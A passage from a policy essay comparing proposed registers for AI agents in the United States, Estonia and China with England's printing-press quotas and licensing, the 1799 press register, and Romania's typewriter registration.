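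Suppose a shopper in Ohio wants an agent to compare prices and place orders at such a retailer. The draft would work roughly as follows:

1. The company that offers the agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC can let companies do this by declaring that they meet its terms.
2. The shopper authorises the agent. The retailer must provide an interface through which the agent can manage purchases and account settings on the same terms as the shopper.
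3. Within 180 days of the registration, the FTC or a private certifier evaluates it. The draft does not make access wait for the result, so the agent could apparently be buying things for months before anyone checks the company.
4. If the company or one of its agents breaks the duties in the draft, the FTC can remove the company from the register.

The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* summarises the registration rule as allowing only agents "registered with the FTC" onto large platforms, but the legal text requires the "custodial user agent provider" to register. So a company running ten million copies of an agent would need only one registration. This also explains how a 180-day evaluation could work for software that may run for ten minutes.

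Individuals who operate an agent solely on their own behalf would also have to register, because the definition of a provider includes them. Someone who downloads a model and builds a shopping agent at home would need to register with the FTC before connecting it to a retailer's interface. If a million people did this, the FTC and its certifiers would have to complete about 5,600 evaluations a day to finish within 180 days. Self-declaration would make the applications manageable, but evaluations at that rate would have to be automatic or very superficial.

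The certifiers are meant to take on some of the oversight by publishing standards for agents at least as strict as the duties in the draft and regularly assessing whether companies meet them. A company with a valid certificate would be presumed to comply, though the FTC could overturn that presumption with evidence. To keep certifiers independent, the draft would bar the FTC from recognising any certifier that a single agent company or platform owns, controls or provides with most of its revenue. But a certifier that got 45% of its income from each of two agent companies would still qualify, even though it would have little incentive to fail either of them.

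### Refusal, removal and the limits of the bill

The draft lets three parties stop an agent. The shopper can withdraw consent, which ends one agent's authority over one account. The retailer can refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or any agent whose provider hasn't registered. The FTC can remove the provider, and all of that provider's agents then lose their right of access to every large platform.

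It is unclear how much misconduct would justify removal. One clause allows it when a provider operates an agent that "has violated" the duties, which suggests a single violation could be enough. A later clause holds the provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations", and Warner's summary refers to repeat violations. The difference matters to a company whose agents take millions of actions a day, because even a very reliable agent will sometimes act against its user's reasonable expectations.

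The duties resemble those of a lawyer or a trustee. An agent must protect the user's data, act with ordinary care and skill, and not benefit itself at the user's expense. It must record its actions as it takes them and show the user that record on request. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The wording leaves doubt about subagents run by the same company. The ban covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", and a court would have to decide whether "operated by another entity" applies to all three nouns. If it does, the company's own subagents need no new consent; otherwise, an agent that starts fifty subagents might need the user's approval for each.

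Platforms would have obligations too, because a retailer could otherwise use security as an excuse to keep competitors out. A platform could set reasonable privacy and security standards and charge for unusually heavy traffic, such as an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. If it rejected an agent under its security standards, it would have to explain why to the FTC and the agent's provider, and give the provider time to fix the problem. The draft provisionally sets this period at 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC. A platform whose own assistant works with its other services would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface.

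An unregistered provider would lose the guaranteed access, but the retailer could still admit the provider's agents, since under the draft a platform "may" refuse them but doesn't have to. A provider that used the interface without registering would also be breaking the act. The FTC would treat this like an unfair or deceptive business practice and would count every affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The draft doesn't prohibit anybody from running an unregistered agent elsewhere, since registration only grants a right of access to certain large platforms.

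That leaves a great deal outside the scheme. Small shops and forums fall below the threshold, and an agent that writes software inside a company isn't dealing with a platform for a user. The scheme would not have covered OpenAI's agents in the July attack either, because no user had authorised them to deal with Hugging Face. The definition of a custodial user agent covers only agents that are already transparent, documented and revocable. A fraudster's agent is none of these, so the register would mostly list companies that intend to behave well. Warner's office argues that registration would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the personality quiz that collected Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica. It might, but only if somebody checks the applications closely, which self-declaration makes less likely.

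Platforms would also need to recognise a registered company's agents. The draft leaves this to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, its registration status and the authority a user has given it. The intelligence official Doug Cossa has separately called for digital IDs for agents. Such IDs could serve cases that Warner's bill does not reach, but only if the agents' operators were required to use them or had a strong reason to do so.

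### China's proposal to explore registration

China's May 2026 Implementation Opinions on AI agents propose exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities. This gives officials a task but places no duty on the people and companies that run agents.

Commentators disagree about whether the document is binding, but its legal form largely rules out using it to require licences or impose fines. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, only national laws, State Council regulations and decisions, and certain local rules can require a licence. The Administrative Penalty Law has a similar list for fines, which also includes formal ministerial rules. The document is a set of opinions, a category on neither list, so a company could not be guilty of running an unlicensed agent under this document alone.

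Companies would still be unwise to ignore it. Officials take direction from opinions of this kind, which can also restate duties companies already have under other laws. A later regulation could also make registration compulsory once a platform exists.

### Whom each register would list

| | Estonia: bill, November 2026 | United States: draft, June 2026 | China: Implementation Opinions, May 2026 |
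|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the register | A code that links a person to software acting for that person | Providers of custodial user agents | Possibly agents, with digital identities |
| Who registers | Individuals, at first with one agent each | Companies, and people who run such an agent for themselves | No one has a duty yet |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, before using a large platform's interface for agents | No |
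| Who can read it | Authorities | The FTC; platforms would be able to check registration status | Not fixed |
| Without registration | No penalty announced; an agent that uses its owner's login looks like the owner | Platforms may refuse the agent, and the FTC can act against a provider that uses the interface anyway | No licence requirement or fine under the document itself |

None of these schemes licenses individual instances. Estonia's scheme would register a person's link to software, and that person could start or stop any number of copies without telling the state. The American draft comes closest to a licence but would apply to the provider as a whole. China has not yet created a duty to register.

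The American draft gives the user one control over individual agents. The shopper in Ohio decides what a particular agent may do on a particular platform and can cancel that permission at any time without affecting the provider's other customers. This works well against an agent that harms its own user, but it doesn't help when the user is committing fraud. In that case, the retailer itself has to notice the fraud and refuse the agent.

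## Limits on the number of printing presses

None of the plans in Estonia, the United States or China would limit how many agents can run or how many companies can offer them. In England, by contrast, the law allowed only twenty master printers, meaning printers with their own workshops, for about half of the period from 1637 to 1695. The limit did not apply to those who worked for the king and the universities.

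A quota gives the printers it admits a reason to help enforce it. Suppose a city has enough work for sixty printers and the government admits only twenty. The twenty can charge more because customers have fewer printers to choose from, and they lose business whenever an outsider sets up a press. They can also spot an outsider easily, because they know who is buying type and which workmen have stopped looking for jobs. The government gets unpaid inspectors, and it can keep them obedient by threatening to take away their valuable places.

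But the twenty licensed printers care more about competition than sedition. They may lose more money to a rival who copies their best-selling almanac than to a stranger who prints a pamphlet against the king, and some may want to print the pamphlet themselves. The other forty printers still know how to print but can no longer legally earn a living from it.

In 1557 Queen Mary gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, a monopoly on printing in exchange for help against seditious books, according to Robertson's *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*. In 1615 the Company limited the City of London to nineteen presses, though British History Online describes similar attempts as mostly ineffectual. The Star Chamber, a royal court, limited the number of master printers to twenty in 1637. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, and by 1649 a government list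 named about sixty printers, nearly all in London. Only three were from the original twenty.

### The clauses of the 1662 Act

After Charles II regained the throne in 1660, Parliament used the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* to restore most of the 1637 rules. In the preamble, it declared that there was "no surer meanes" of preventing seditious books than reducing the number of presses.

Carpenters had to tell the Company who the customer was before building a press, as did smiths before forging its ironwork and founders before casting type. Anyone who set up a press or rented a cellar to a printer also had to give notice. Each failure to do so carried a £5 fine, half of which went to whoever sued.

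Parliament let existing shops stay open but banned new master printers until deaths and other departures had brought the number down to twenty, and it limited master type founders to four. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London would then fill each vacancy. A master printer could keep two presses, or three after serving as master or upper warden of the Company, so the twenty could normally have between forty and sixty presses among them. Newcomers had to give a £300 bond, backed by guarantors, as security that they would print only licensed books.

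A printer with a place in the quota still needed a licence for each title and had to enter it in the Company's register. Judges licensed law books, secretaries of state licensed books on history and politics, and bishops or university heads licensed most others. Printers had to put their names on each work, and the author's name too if the licenser asked for it. The printer's name identified the workshop directly, without a code to look up. The penalty for leaving the name off was the loss of the copies and the destruction of the press and type.

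Parliament also dealt with the workers a quota would leave without jobs. It blamed "secret Printing in corners" partly on unemployed journeymen, qualified workers who had no shop of their own. Even if they didn't need the help, master printers without a journeyman had to hire any competent one who asked or pay £5. Journeymen who refused a job faced at least three months in prison.

The king's messengers could search for unlicensed printing with a warrant from the king or a secretary of state. The Company's master and wardens could search with a constable, at any time, wherever they had some reason to suspect it. A first offence barred the offender from the trade for three years, and a second barred them for life. Courts could add fines, prison or corporal punishment, but not death or maiming.

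The Act made several exceptions. Peers and people outside the book trade could be searched only under a special warrant signed by the king or a secretary of state. An earlier bill had failed in 1661 because the Commons would not exempt peers, as Deazley (2008) recounts in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*. The city of York could keep a press, and one clause allowed a printer called John Streater to carry on as if Parliament had never passed the Act. Treadwell (2002), in *The stationers and the printing acts*, attributes some of these exceptions to groups and individuals who lobbied the parliamentary committee.

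### London's printing houses in 1668

Six years later, in July 1668, officials made a list of London's printing houses:

| Printing houses | Number |
|---|---|
| King's printing offices | 3 |
| John Streater | 1 |
| Other master printers | 20 |
| Printers' widows | 4 |
| Custom house printer | 1 |
| Set up since the Act and contrary to it | 4 |
| Total | 33 |

The list has exactly twenty ordinary masters, which matches the quota. But a second survey from the same year counted 65 presses in 26 houses, besides two for making proofs. Streater and James Flesher each had five, although even a former head of the Company could normally keep only three. The officials planned to indict three of the four illegal printers at the next court session. The survey lists the fourth, Edward Oakes, with two presses and two workmen, and has no note about an indictment.

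The number of printers had fallen. Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer who became the government's Surveyor of the Press, estimated in 1663 that London had sixty. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) similarly suggests that perhaps three times the permitted number were at work in the first years of the Act. However, plague struck the city in 1665, and L'Estrange reported that it had killed eighty printers, a figure that must include workmen. The Great Fire followed in 1666, and the 1668 list names eight masters put out of business by the fire. Plague and fire therefore created many of the vacancies, though the Act may have stopped newcomers from filling them.

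The limit on where people could print held better. Kazan (2023), in *Liberating the Press*, credits the Act with keeping presses out of English towns other than London, York, Oxford and Cambridge until 1695. At least one press did operate elsewhere, printing political broadsides about the Prince of Orange at Exeter in 1688, when royal authority was collapsing. A new press was probably much easier to spot in a provincial town than in London, where an illegal printer could buy paper and hire workers without attracting attention.

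Licensing individual titles worked far less well. Kazan reports that the bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items known to survive from 1668 and found a licence on only 52, or 11%. Some of the others didn't need one, because the Act exempted official papers and the king had granted certain printers special rights, but these exceptions probably don't explain most of the gap. Even in royalist Oxford, fewer than half the items had a licence. Religious dissenters also published on a large scale. *The First Century of Quaker Printers* cites an estimate that Quakers produced more than 6,000 publications in the second half of the century, a period that includes some years when the Act was not in force.

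Prosecutions were rare at first. L'Estrange complained in 1663 that the authorities had prosecuted only one bookseller since the king's return and fined none. That changed after he became Surveyor in August. Nipps found dozens of arrest warrants for his use in the 1660s, and officials also pursued shoemakers and fishmongers who sold books without permission. The bookseller Francis Smith claimed to have been a prisoner forty times in twenty-four years.

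The harshest case was a prosecution for treason, not unlicensed printing. In February 1664 a court sentenced the printer John Twyn to death for a book that called for the king's overthrow. Searchers had found the type broken up and the printed sheets thrown down some stairs. The jury included Flesher and the king's printer Thomas Roycroft, who between them had nine presses in the 1668 survey, so members of the privileged trade did help to punish a less fortunate colleague.

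### Failed enforcement or selective enforcement

Historians have often treated figures like McKenzie's as proof that the Act failed, and there were many practical reasons for it to fail. Licensers were unpaid and often didn't read the whole manuscript. One of them, Edmund Bohun, complained of having to read six or eight hours a day just to keep up.

*'Very Knaves Besides'* (Reutcke, 2020) questions whether the people in charge ever wanted full enforcement. It examines how three enforcers, the Stationers' Company, L'Estrange and Henry Compton, the bishop of London, dealt with the illegal trade in Catholic books. Each used the Act for their own purposes, and at times they informally tolerated printers and booksellers who handled Catholic works. Reutcke argues that Parliament kept renewing the Act because it was so flexible. A companion study, *Catholic print networks in Restoration England,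 1660-1688* (Reutcke, 2020), describes a small but thriving London market in Catholic books. Catholics and Protestants ran it together, helped by uncertainty about which books counted as "popish".

Kazan similarly concludes that, in printing generally, the government never aimed to license every book. Instead, it used the lack of a licence as grounds for acting against books it disliked for other reasons. If nearly nine titles in ten had no licence, an official could find an offence in almost any print shop and choose which offences to pursue.

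The evidence for selective enforcement is strongest for Catholic books. For other printing, officials who chose to be lenient are often hard to distinguish from those who were overworked, because neither left much trace in the records. The motives of the Stationers' Company are clearer. The booksellers who dominated it wanted many competing printers to keep printing cheap, and they used their search powers mainly to protect titles they owned. Independent traders accused members of seizing unlicensed books and then selling them.

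L'Estrange therefore objected to letting the Company regulate itself. He also saw that excluding printers from the trade turned them into suspects, since men without lawful work had to "play the Knaves in Corners" or go hungry. He wanted to cut the number of printers in London from sixty to twenty and support the displaced ones by fining booksellers who had sold seditious sermons. He estimated that the booksellers had made £3,300 from one such book.

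Printers petitioned for a separate company of their own. Their petitions came close to a threat, implying that without a monopoly they would have to print treason to make a living. The petitions failed, and the government instead tightened its control over the existing Company. Under a new charter in 1684, the London aldermen had to approve the Company's leaders, and in return only members could sell or bind books in London and Westminster.

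The loyalty this secured helped the next king, James II, a Catholic. In September 1686 the Stationers seized copies of a book explaining how the Church of England differed from Rome, while the king's printer published translations of French Catholic works. Protestants who had supported using the Act against Catholic books could now see it used against Protestant ones.

The Act was not in force between 1679 and 1685. Opposition papers flourished at first, and by March 1681 there were twenty-three periodicals. Charles II then attacked the opposition papers with proclamations, trials and a loyal newspaper that L'Estrange edited. By August 1684 only four periodicals remained, one of them the weekly count of London's deaths. A determined king could evidently suppress newspapers without a quota on printers, at least while the courts cooperated.

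### Why the Commons refused to renew the Act

Parliament passed the Act for only two years, then extended it in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1664* and again in 1665, this time until the end of the first session of the next parliament. Because Charles II kept the same parliament until 1679, this seemingly short extension lasted more than thirteen years. The opposition then refused to renew the Act because it needed the press for its campaign to keep James off the throne. A loyal parliament revived the Act for James in 1685.

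By the time the Licensing Act came up for renewal again in 1693, James II had fled and support for the Act had weakened. The Commons included the renewal in a bill covering many expiring laws, and the bill passed by only 99 votes to 80. Some members of the House of Lords proposed allowing any book to appear without a licence if it named its author and printer, as John Milton had suggested in 1644, but the Lords rejected the proposal.

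Economic complaints were now prominent. Independent printers, booksellers and bookbinders told the Commons that the limit had driven most of the trade to Holland, and that without it England would employ more than twice as many printers. James Harrington, who defended the Act, replied that English printers should be grateful for the limit because it made them much better paid than the Dutch. He also warned that Dutch books would destroy the English trade without import controls.

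In a memorandum written in the winter of 1694–95, the philosopher John Locke, an author and buyer of books, called the Stationers a "lazy, ignorant Company" whose monopoly on classical authors produced badly printed, overpriced books. He argued that it was absurd for anyone alive to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed. For newer books, he suggested ownership might last fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing.

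In February 1695 the Commons rejected a committee's recommendation to renew the Act. The Lords put the renewal back into the bill on expiring laws. Edward Clarke, an MP and close friend of Locke, then took the Commons' reasons for opposing renewal to the Lords, who gave way on 18 April. The Act expired on 3 May.

The Commons argued that the Act had not achieved its purpose and that ordinary courts could punish seditious writers. They objected to the Company's monopoly on the classics, the barriers that kept printers from their trade and the searches of private homes. They also complained that the Act prohibited "offensive" books without defining the term and let the courts decide the punishments.

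Deazley concludes that these reasons were mostly about trade and had little to do with free speech. Kazan disagrees, noting that Locke's memorandum began by criticizing vague words like "heretical" and defended a person's liberty to print whatever they could lawfully speak. Deazley is right that trade took up most of the memorandum. But the government also used the limits on trade to restrict what people could read, so removing them weakened censorship whether or not that was members' main aim.

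Kazan also asks why familiar arguments succeeded in 1695. One reason is that Parliament had become more hostile to monopolies granted by the king. The Commons' reasons support this directly, since in them the Commons questioned the Crown's right to grant exclusive printing rights. Kazan adds that the government now borrowed from the public, including through the new Bank of England, and needed a freer press to keep lenders informed and confident. That is plausible, but the evidence is more circumstantial.

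The expiry date probably decided the outcome. In April 1695 the Lords wanted to keep the Act and the Commons did not. The Lords could have blocked the repeal of a permanent Act, but this one was about to expire, so the Commons could end it by refusing to renew it. Parliament then failed to agree on a replacement. Clarke's bill, which had no compulsory licensing, failed in the same session. Of nine further press bills between 1695 and 1710, the Lords passed one and the Commons none.

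### After the limit ended

Kazan reports 50 printing presses in London in 1695 and 150 by 1705. Surveyors had counted 65 presses in 1668, so Kazan's figures may refer to printing houses, but either way the number tripled in ten years. Printers opened in Bristol in 1695, in Shrewsbury and Plymouth in 1696, and in Exeter in 1698. Harrington's prediction that the Dutch would destroy the English printing trade was wrong.

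Newspapers changed even faster. The official *London Gazette* was the only newspaper at the start of 1695, but by the end of the year it had three widely read competitors, the *Post Boy*, the *Flying Post* and the *Post Man*. In 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week, and by the mid-1720s there were about two dozen provincial papers. The end of the quota was only partly responsible for this growth. Parliament had also decided in 1694 to require elections at least every three years, and the nine general elections between 1695 and 1713 created a large demand for political writing.

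The quota of four master founders probably also left England with too few people who could cast good type. Early in the eighteenth century, most English printers outside Oxford still had to get good type from Holland, and the publisher Jacob Tonson reportedly spent about £300 on it. The same could happen if a government tried to limit AI agents by licensing only a handful of companies to supply computing power. Other companies would have little chance to learn the business, and users who could buy computing power abroad would keep running agents.

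After 1695, the government could still prosecute printers for sedition or treason, and officials continued to use general warrants, which allowed searches without naming a specific cause. In the following decade, the politician Robert Harley focused more on influencing readers, with help from the writer Daniel Defoe, and punished selected publications after they appeared.

### Two modern readings of this history

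*Understanding technology regulation through history* (Cinar, 2025) examines how England regulated printing from the late fifteenth century to the early eighteenth. Cinar finds that people needed both economic power and a direct stake in the technology to influence the rules, and concludes that involving diverse interest groups was essential to "mitigate potential complications".

The making of the 1662 Act is a difficult case for the second conclusion. Many interests took part, including the Crown, the Church, the Stationers, the universities, the peers and John Streater. Most gained a privilege or an exemption, and the restrictions fell on everyone else. Broad participation did more good in the 1690s, when independent printers and scholars who bore the cost of the monopoly also got a hearing. The number of groups seems to have mattered less than whether they included the people the restrictions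 would harm.

A quota on AI agents would invite similar bargaining. Large providers could accept a limit that protected them from smaller competitors and offer to report unlicensed agents in return. They would know the market well, as the Stationers did, but they would also have a reason to report a harmless competitor before a dangerous customer of their own. People who run small agents at home would be in the position of the excluded printers, and would probably have no one to lobby for them.

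Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) argues that governments should regulate the effects of a technology rather than the technology itself. Anyone could copy Gutenberg's press, and the commentary points out that thousands of AI models are now as freely available. It recommends applying existing laws on fraud and discrimination to AI, with audits and oversight that depend on the risk.

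Its historical example fits poorly with this advice. In 1515 Pope Leo X, unable to control the presses themselves, forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. The 1662 Act similarly required a licence for each book. In England, licensing books worked less well than limiting presses. By 1668 only four of London's thirty-three printing houses were openly illegal, but nearly nine in ten titles had no licence. A government that tried to approve every action of every agent would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

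The advice is more convincing if regulating effects means punishing harm after it happens, as England mostly did after 1695. Bohun, the overworked licenser, had warned that a pamphlet would do much of its mischief before anyone was punished. Ministers could at least publish a reply, and readers could change their minds. Some mistakes by agents are just as easy to correct, such as a hotel booking that the traveller can cancel. But if an agent deletes a hospital's records or sends someone's savings abroad, a later prosecution may not bring them back, so the case for checking the agent beforehand is much stronger in such cases.

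## Registers of individual presses, typewriters and copiers

For about a century after the Licensing Act expired in 1695, a printer in England could set up a press without telling the government. In 1799 Parliament required owners to report their presses to a local official, though it did not bring back the quota. Communist Romania imposed a similar duty on typewriter owners in 1950 and again in 1983. These laws are the closest precedents for a register of every AI agent, because they applied to each machine, whether its owner was harmless or dangerous.

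### The Unlawful Societies Act of 1799

In 1799 Britain was at war with France and faced a rebellion in Ireland, and ministers feared that secret societies were planning another at home. *The Unlawful Societies Act 1799* (Prescott, 2000) describes one of the reports that reached the Home Office that April. A distiller in Battersea had told an MP that someone had invited one of his workers to join a society in Wandsworth. The society required a secret oath and paid a shilling for each attendance.

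Such societies also handed out political papers. Printers were already legally responsible for what they printed, but Parliament complained that they escaped liability by printing in secret. The Unlawful Societies Act therefore set rules for tracing printed papers to whoever had ordered them. Owners of presses, and founders who cast type, had to register with the clerk of the peace, who kept the records of the county's magistrates. Anyone who printed something for distribution had to put their name and full address on it. Printers who worked for pay also had to keep one copy of each job for six months, write the customer's name and address on it and show it to any magistrate who asked.

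An official who picked up a handbill against the government could read the printer's address on it, go to the shop and find out who had paid for the job. The register could help when a printer left the address off or made one up. The official could check a suspicious name against the list, and anyone who kept an unlisted press had broken the law even if nobody could connect the press to a seditious sheet.

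The same Act was stricter with lecture rooms and reading rooms that charged for admission, which needed a licence from the magistrates. Alehouses didn't need one for newspaper reading, so many people read the news there. In Ireland, the law also provided for licences to keep a press.

Many English printers did register. *Warwickshire Printers Notices, 1799-1866* (Morgan, 1970) draws on the notices that printers in one county sent to the clerk. *A Directory of Printers and Others in Allied Trades* (Todd, 1972) collates the records for London, Middlesex and Surrey, and Bedfordshire Archives' *Registration of Printing Presses* catalogues applications from a third area. We can't tell from these records how many owners never registered. But registering seems to have become routine for printers, since the Warwickshire notices continue until three years before the duty ended.

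### A fine for every copy

The penalty for leaving off the address was £20 per copy, and whoever reported the offence got half. A printer who forgot the address on 1,000 handbills therefore owed £20,000.

In March 1811 the MP Henry Martin presented a petition from printers, booksellers and publishers, which appears in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The petitioners explained that informers kept prosecuting printers because they paid no costs if they lost and could prosecute the same printer again with any copy that had not yet led to a fine. Magistrates had no power to reduce the fine, and printers had no right of appeal to a higher court.

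Some informers set traps. Martin told the Commons about people who knew that many copies of an old edition of Cicero, from the Dutch publisher Elzevir, lacked title pages, and who asked printers to supply new ones. Every printer but one left off their address, because a modern address would have shown that the page was not original. The penalties came to more than £100,000, and a witness admitted that he had ordered the pages so that he could report the printers.

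Other printers made mistakes. One gave his address as Paternoster Row but forgot to add "London", and had to explain to the magistrates why he should not pay £20,000. In Southampton, the bakers wanted to tell the town that they were losing money at the official price of bread. They needed 1,000 copies quickly, but their printer, Cunningham, was away. His shop broke the rule by accident, and he too faced a £20,000 penalty. According to Hansard, the government later let him off, but Martin pointed out that the informer might still be able to sue for the other half of the penalty and keep Cunningham in prison for life.

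Members of Parliament had broken the law as well. One member thought three-quarters of the House might be liable, because many members gave their tenants printed rent receipts. Senior court officials had issued printed warrants without a printer's name, and Parliament had to pass an act to protect them.

The petitioners said that every prosecution had concerned innocent or even useful printing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their explanation is convincing. Printers of sedition take care to avoid detection, so the rule tends to catch honest printers who, in a hurry, forget a line on something like a notice about stolen goods. Martin challenged the attorney general to name a prosecution that had failed because nobody could find the printer, and Hansard records no example in reply. The rule may still have discouraged some printers from taking seditious work, which court records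 would not show.

The attorney general worried that a single £20 fine for a whole print run would deter no one with a serious purpose. In April the two men agreed on a compromise that let a magistrate impose at most 25 fines (£500 in total) or reduce the penalty to £5, and let printers appeal. Parliament also exempted banknotes, bills of lading, insurance policies and other business papers that year.

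A law on AI agents could easily repeat the original mistake, because software makes copies faster than a press. If the law imposed a fine for each message and an agent sent 5,000 messages with a wrong identifier, a single error in its settings would count as 5,000 offences. Warner's draft, which counts by affected user, carries less of this risk because the FTC could presumably take account of an honest mistake.

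### The end of private prosecutions

The compromise of 1811 left informers with their share of the fines. In 1839 Parliament cut the maximum fine to £5 a copy and allowed only the attorney general, the solicitor general or their Scottish counterpart to sue. A case brought by anyone else was void, and the new act also ended some cases already under way. Informers had caused trouble well beyond the printing trade. In the *Metropolitan Police Courts Act 1839*, Parliament complained that a fixed share of penalties encouraged the "corrupt Practices of Common Informers", and it allowed London magistrates to reduce that share. In 1846 Parliament gave the law officers control over the remaining fines under the 1799 Act too.

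The duties stayed in force, but the people who had profited from enforcing them were gone, and the government seldom enforced them itself. Printers still had a commercial reason to put their address on their work. *Acts of Parliament Relating to Printers* notes that a printer who failed to do so could not recover his expenses, so a customer could presumably refuse to pay.

Publishers of newspapers and cheap pamphlets also had to register with the stamp office, which collected the tax on newspapers, and find people to guarantee that they would pay if a court convicted them of libel. In 1859 the MP Acton Ayrton, who wanted to repeal all these laws, told the Commons what had happened when the office tried to revive them three years earlier. Publishers in the country went to their friends for guarantees, at some inconvenience. Some London publishers ignored the announcement, and someone sent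 the officials a paper called the *Free Press* with a challenge to prosecute it. Somebody else sent in a pamphlet and asked them to register it. The officials replied that they would have to read it first. People then sent them a pile of other pamphlets, and the officials stopped answering.

Ayrton argued that the laws burdened honest publishers without stopping determined criminals, who were unlikely to give the government evidence against themselves. The solicitor general largely agreed. In Hansard's report, he said that people ignored many of these rules every day and that no law officer would enforce them.

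In April 1859, the government was willing to drop guarantees that nobody enforced but reserved its opinion on the registers, according to Hansard. That July, Hansard reported, Sir George Lewis told the Commons that the register of newspaper owners mattered mainly to private individuals and much less to the government. He presumably meant people who wanted to sue a newspaper for libel and needed to know who owned it.

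Parliament found a way to help such people without keeping a general list. *The Newspapers, Printers, and Reading Rooms Repeal Act, 1869* ended the registration of presses and type founders but still required printers to put their address on each item and keep a copy marked with the customer's name. It also kept a rule that let a libel plaintiff ask a court to make a defendant reveal a newspaper's printer, publisher or owner, though the plaintiff could use the answer only in that case. Pairwise codes for AI agents would similarly leave it to a court to order a name revealed.

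### A dormant law in Tynemouth

Lord Lansdowne, who moved the repeal in the House of Lords, said that the laws were made for an emergency that had passed, and that the law of libel gave enough protection. He added that people sometimes still used the old acts to pursue personal grudges.

The government had used one of them two months earlier. In March 1869 opponents of a religious lecturer named Murphy asked the home secretary to stop him from speaking in a hired room in Tynemouth. The home secretary answered that the magistrates had no such power, but then learned of the 1799 Act's rule on lecture rooms. Because Murphy planned to charge twopence for admission, the home secretary let local officials warn that anyone who paid to attend would risk a £20 fine. A bill to repeal the rule came before the Commons within days.

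The lord chancellor defended this decision by saying that people had fired guns into the room during an earlier lecture by Murphy. According to Hansard, Lord Cairns replied that anyone who disliked a lecture would now know that they only had to shoot through the window. The dispute concerned the licence for rooms, not the register of presses, but it exposed a weakness in the reforms of 1839 and 1846. Those reforms allowed only the government's law officers to prosecute, which protected the public from greedy informers but still let the government revive a forgotten rule whenever it needed one.

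### Typewriters in Romania

In July 1950 Romania ordered owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the police, then called the militia. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), a one-page report that the agency had not evaluated, says the real aim was to take the machines away from people the regime distrusted. Officials hoped this would stop anti-government leaflets, calls for sabotage and insulting letters to party officials.

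A new decree under Nicolae Ceaușescu, which took effect on 28 April 1983, required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, with the stated aim of preventing anti-Communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Copying machines also came under new restrictions, which Radio Free Europe's *Situation Report* (1983) covered ten days before the decree took effect. The government was still trying to stop leaflets thirty-three years after its first attempt, so either the earlier register had failed or officials had let it lapse.

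The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine that campaigned for Romania's Hungarian minority, reported that police stations "fingerprinted" typewriters. This presumably meant taking a typed sample from each machine. A typewriter's letters wear unevenly, so one machine might print a broken "e" and a "t" that sits slightly below the line. If the police find a leaflet with the same faults, they can match it to the sample and look up the owner.

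Searching the samples without a computer would have been slow. Suppose a county had 10,000 typewriters and a clerk needed five minutes to compare the leaflet with each sample. This would take 833 hours, or about 42 hours if the typeface narrowed the search to 500 machines. Samples would also go out of date as the letters wore down or a repairer replaced them. And a match would identify the typewriter's owner, who might have lent it to a neighbour or shared it with ten colleagues.

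The magazine also reported that the police refused permits to "enemies of the regime". If this is right, the Romanian register was really a licensing system that could deny typewriters to suspected critics before they had typed anything.

The most detailed case in the magazine is that of Ilona Bartha, who did not want to use her typewriter. Her husband, a former journalist, had left the heavy old machine in the attic of a house that she now shared with several other families. She walked to the police station to report it. An officer told her to bring it in, and she answered that it was too heavy and that the police could keep it if they sent someone to fetch it. A week later they took the typewriter and arrested her for owning an unregistered one. She received three months in jail.

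This story comes from a campaigning magazine, which may have got some of it wrong. If it is accurate, it is evidence that the police used the decree against ownership. It does not show whether typed samples helped them find authors, because nobody accused Bartha of writing anything.

### Samizdat and the police

Critics of Communist governments often circulated their work as samizdat, from the Russian for "self-publishing". In the simplest method, a typist loaded a typewriter with several thin sheets separated by carbon paper and gave the copies to friends, who could retype the text and pass it on.

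This made a register of typewriters much less useful for finding an author. Suppose the author typed six copies, each of the six readers typed six more, and each of their readers did the same. That would produce 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 copies from 43 typewriters. If the police found one of these copies at random, there would be a 1 in 43 chance that it came from the author's machine. Otherwise, even a perfect match would lead them to a reader who might never have met the author. They could still punish that reader, or work backwards by demanding to know where the text had come from.

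Police forces had other ways to find out who had written a text. Securitas Imperii, a Czech publication, describes how Czechoslovakia's secret police, the StB, looked for people who wrote illegal texts. Officers opened a file on each case and relied mainly on informers, bugging, surveillance and ordinary forensic work. Forensic experts looked for traces the writer had left on the document and for individual features of the lettering. For serious cases, the StB kept a national collection of the texts, along with comparison material, experts' findings and details of the people it had identified. In 1983 it began to build a central record of samizdat because the amount in circulation was growing.

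The StB's collection listed documents, while the Romanian register listed machines. A collection of documents can be useful even when the police don't know who owns a typewriter. If two leaflets from different years have the same broken "e", they probably came from the same machine. If an informer then names a suspect, the police can seize that person's typewriter and compare it with both leaflets. A register might have given the StB a suspect sooner, but the growth of samizdat suggests that identifying typewriters was not its only difficulty. Even when the police caught one typist, other readers could keep copying the text.

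Romania's secret police, the Securitate, also gathered information without relying on the typewriter decree. Private letters were among its preferred sources, according to Radio Romania International's *Romanians in Correspondence in the 80s*. By reading them, officers could find critics who wrote by hand and had never owned a typewriter.

Registration added an offence that was easy to prove. The police only had to find an unregistered typewriter to convict the person keeping it, whereas convicting someone of writing a leaflet required connecting that person to the text. The rule gave cautious people a good reason to get rid of a machine or never buy one, even if they only wanted to type letters to relatives. It probably did more to discourage ownership than to identify authors, although it is unclear how many people gave up their typewriters.

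### Similar registers under different governments

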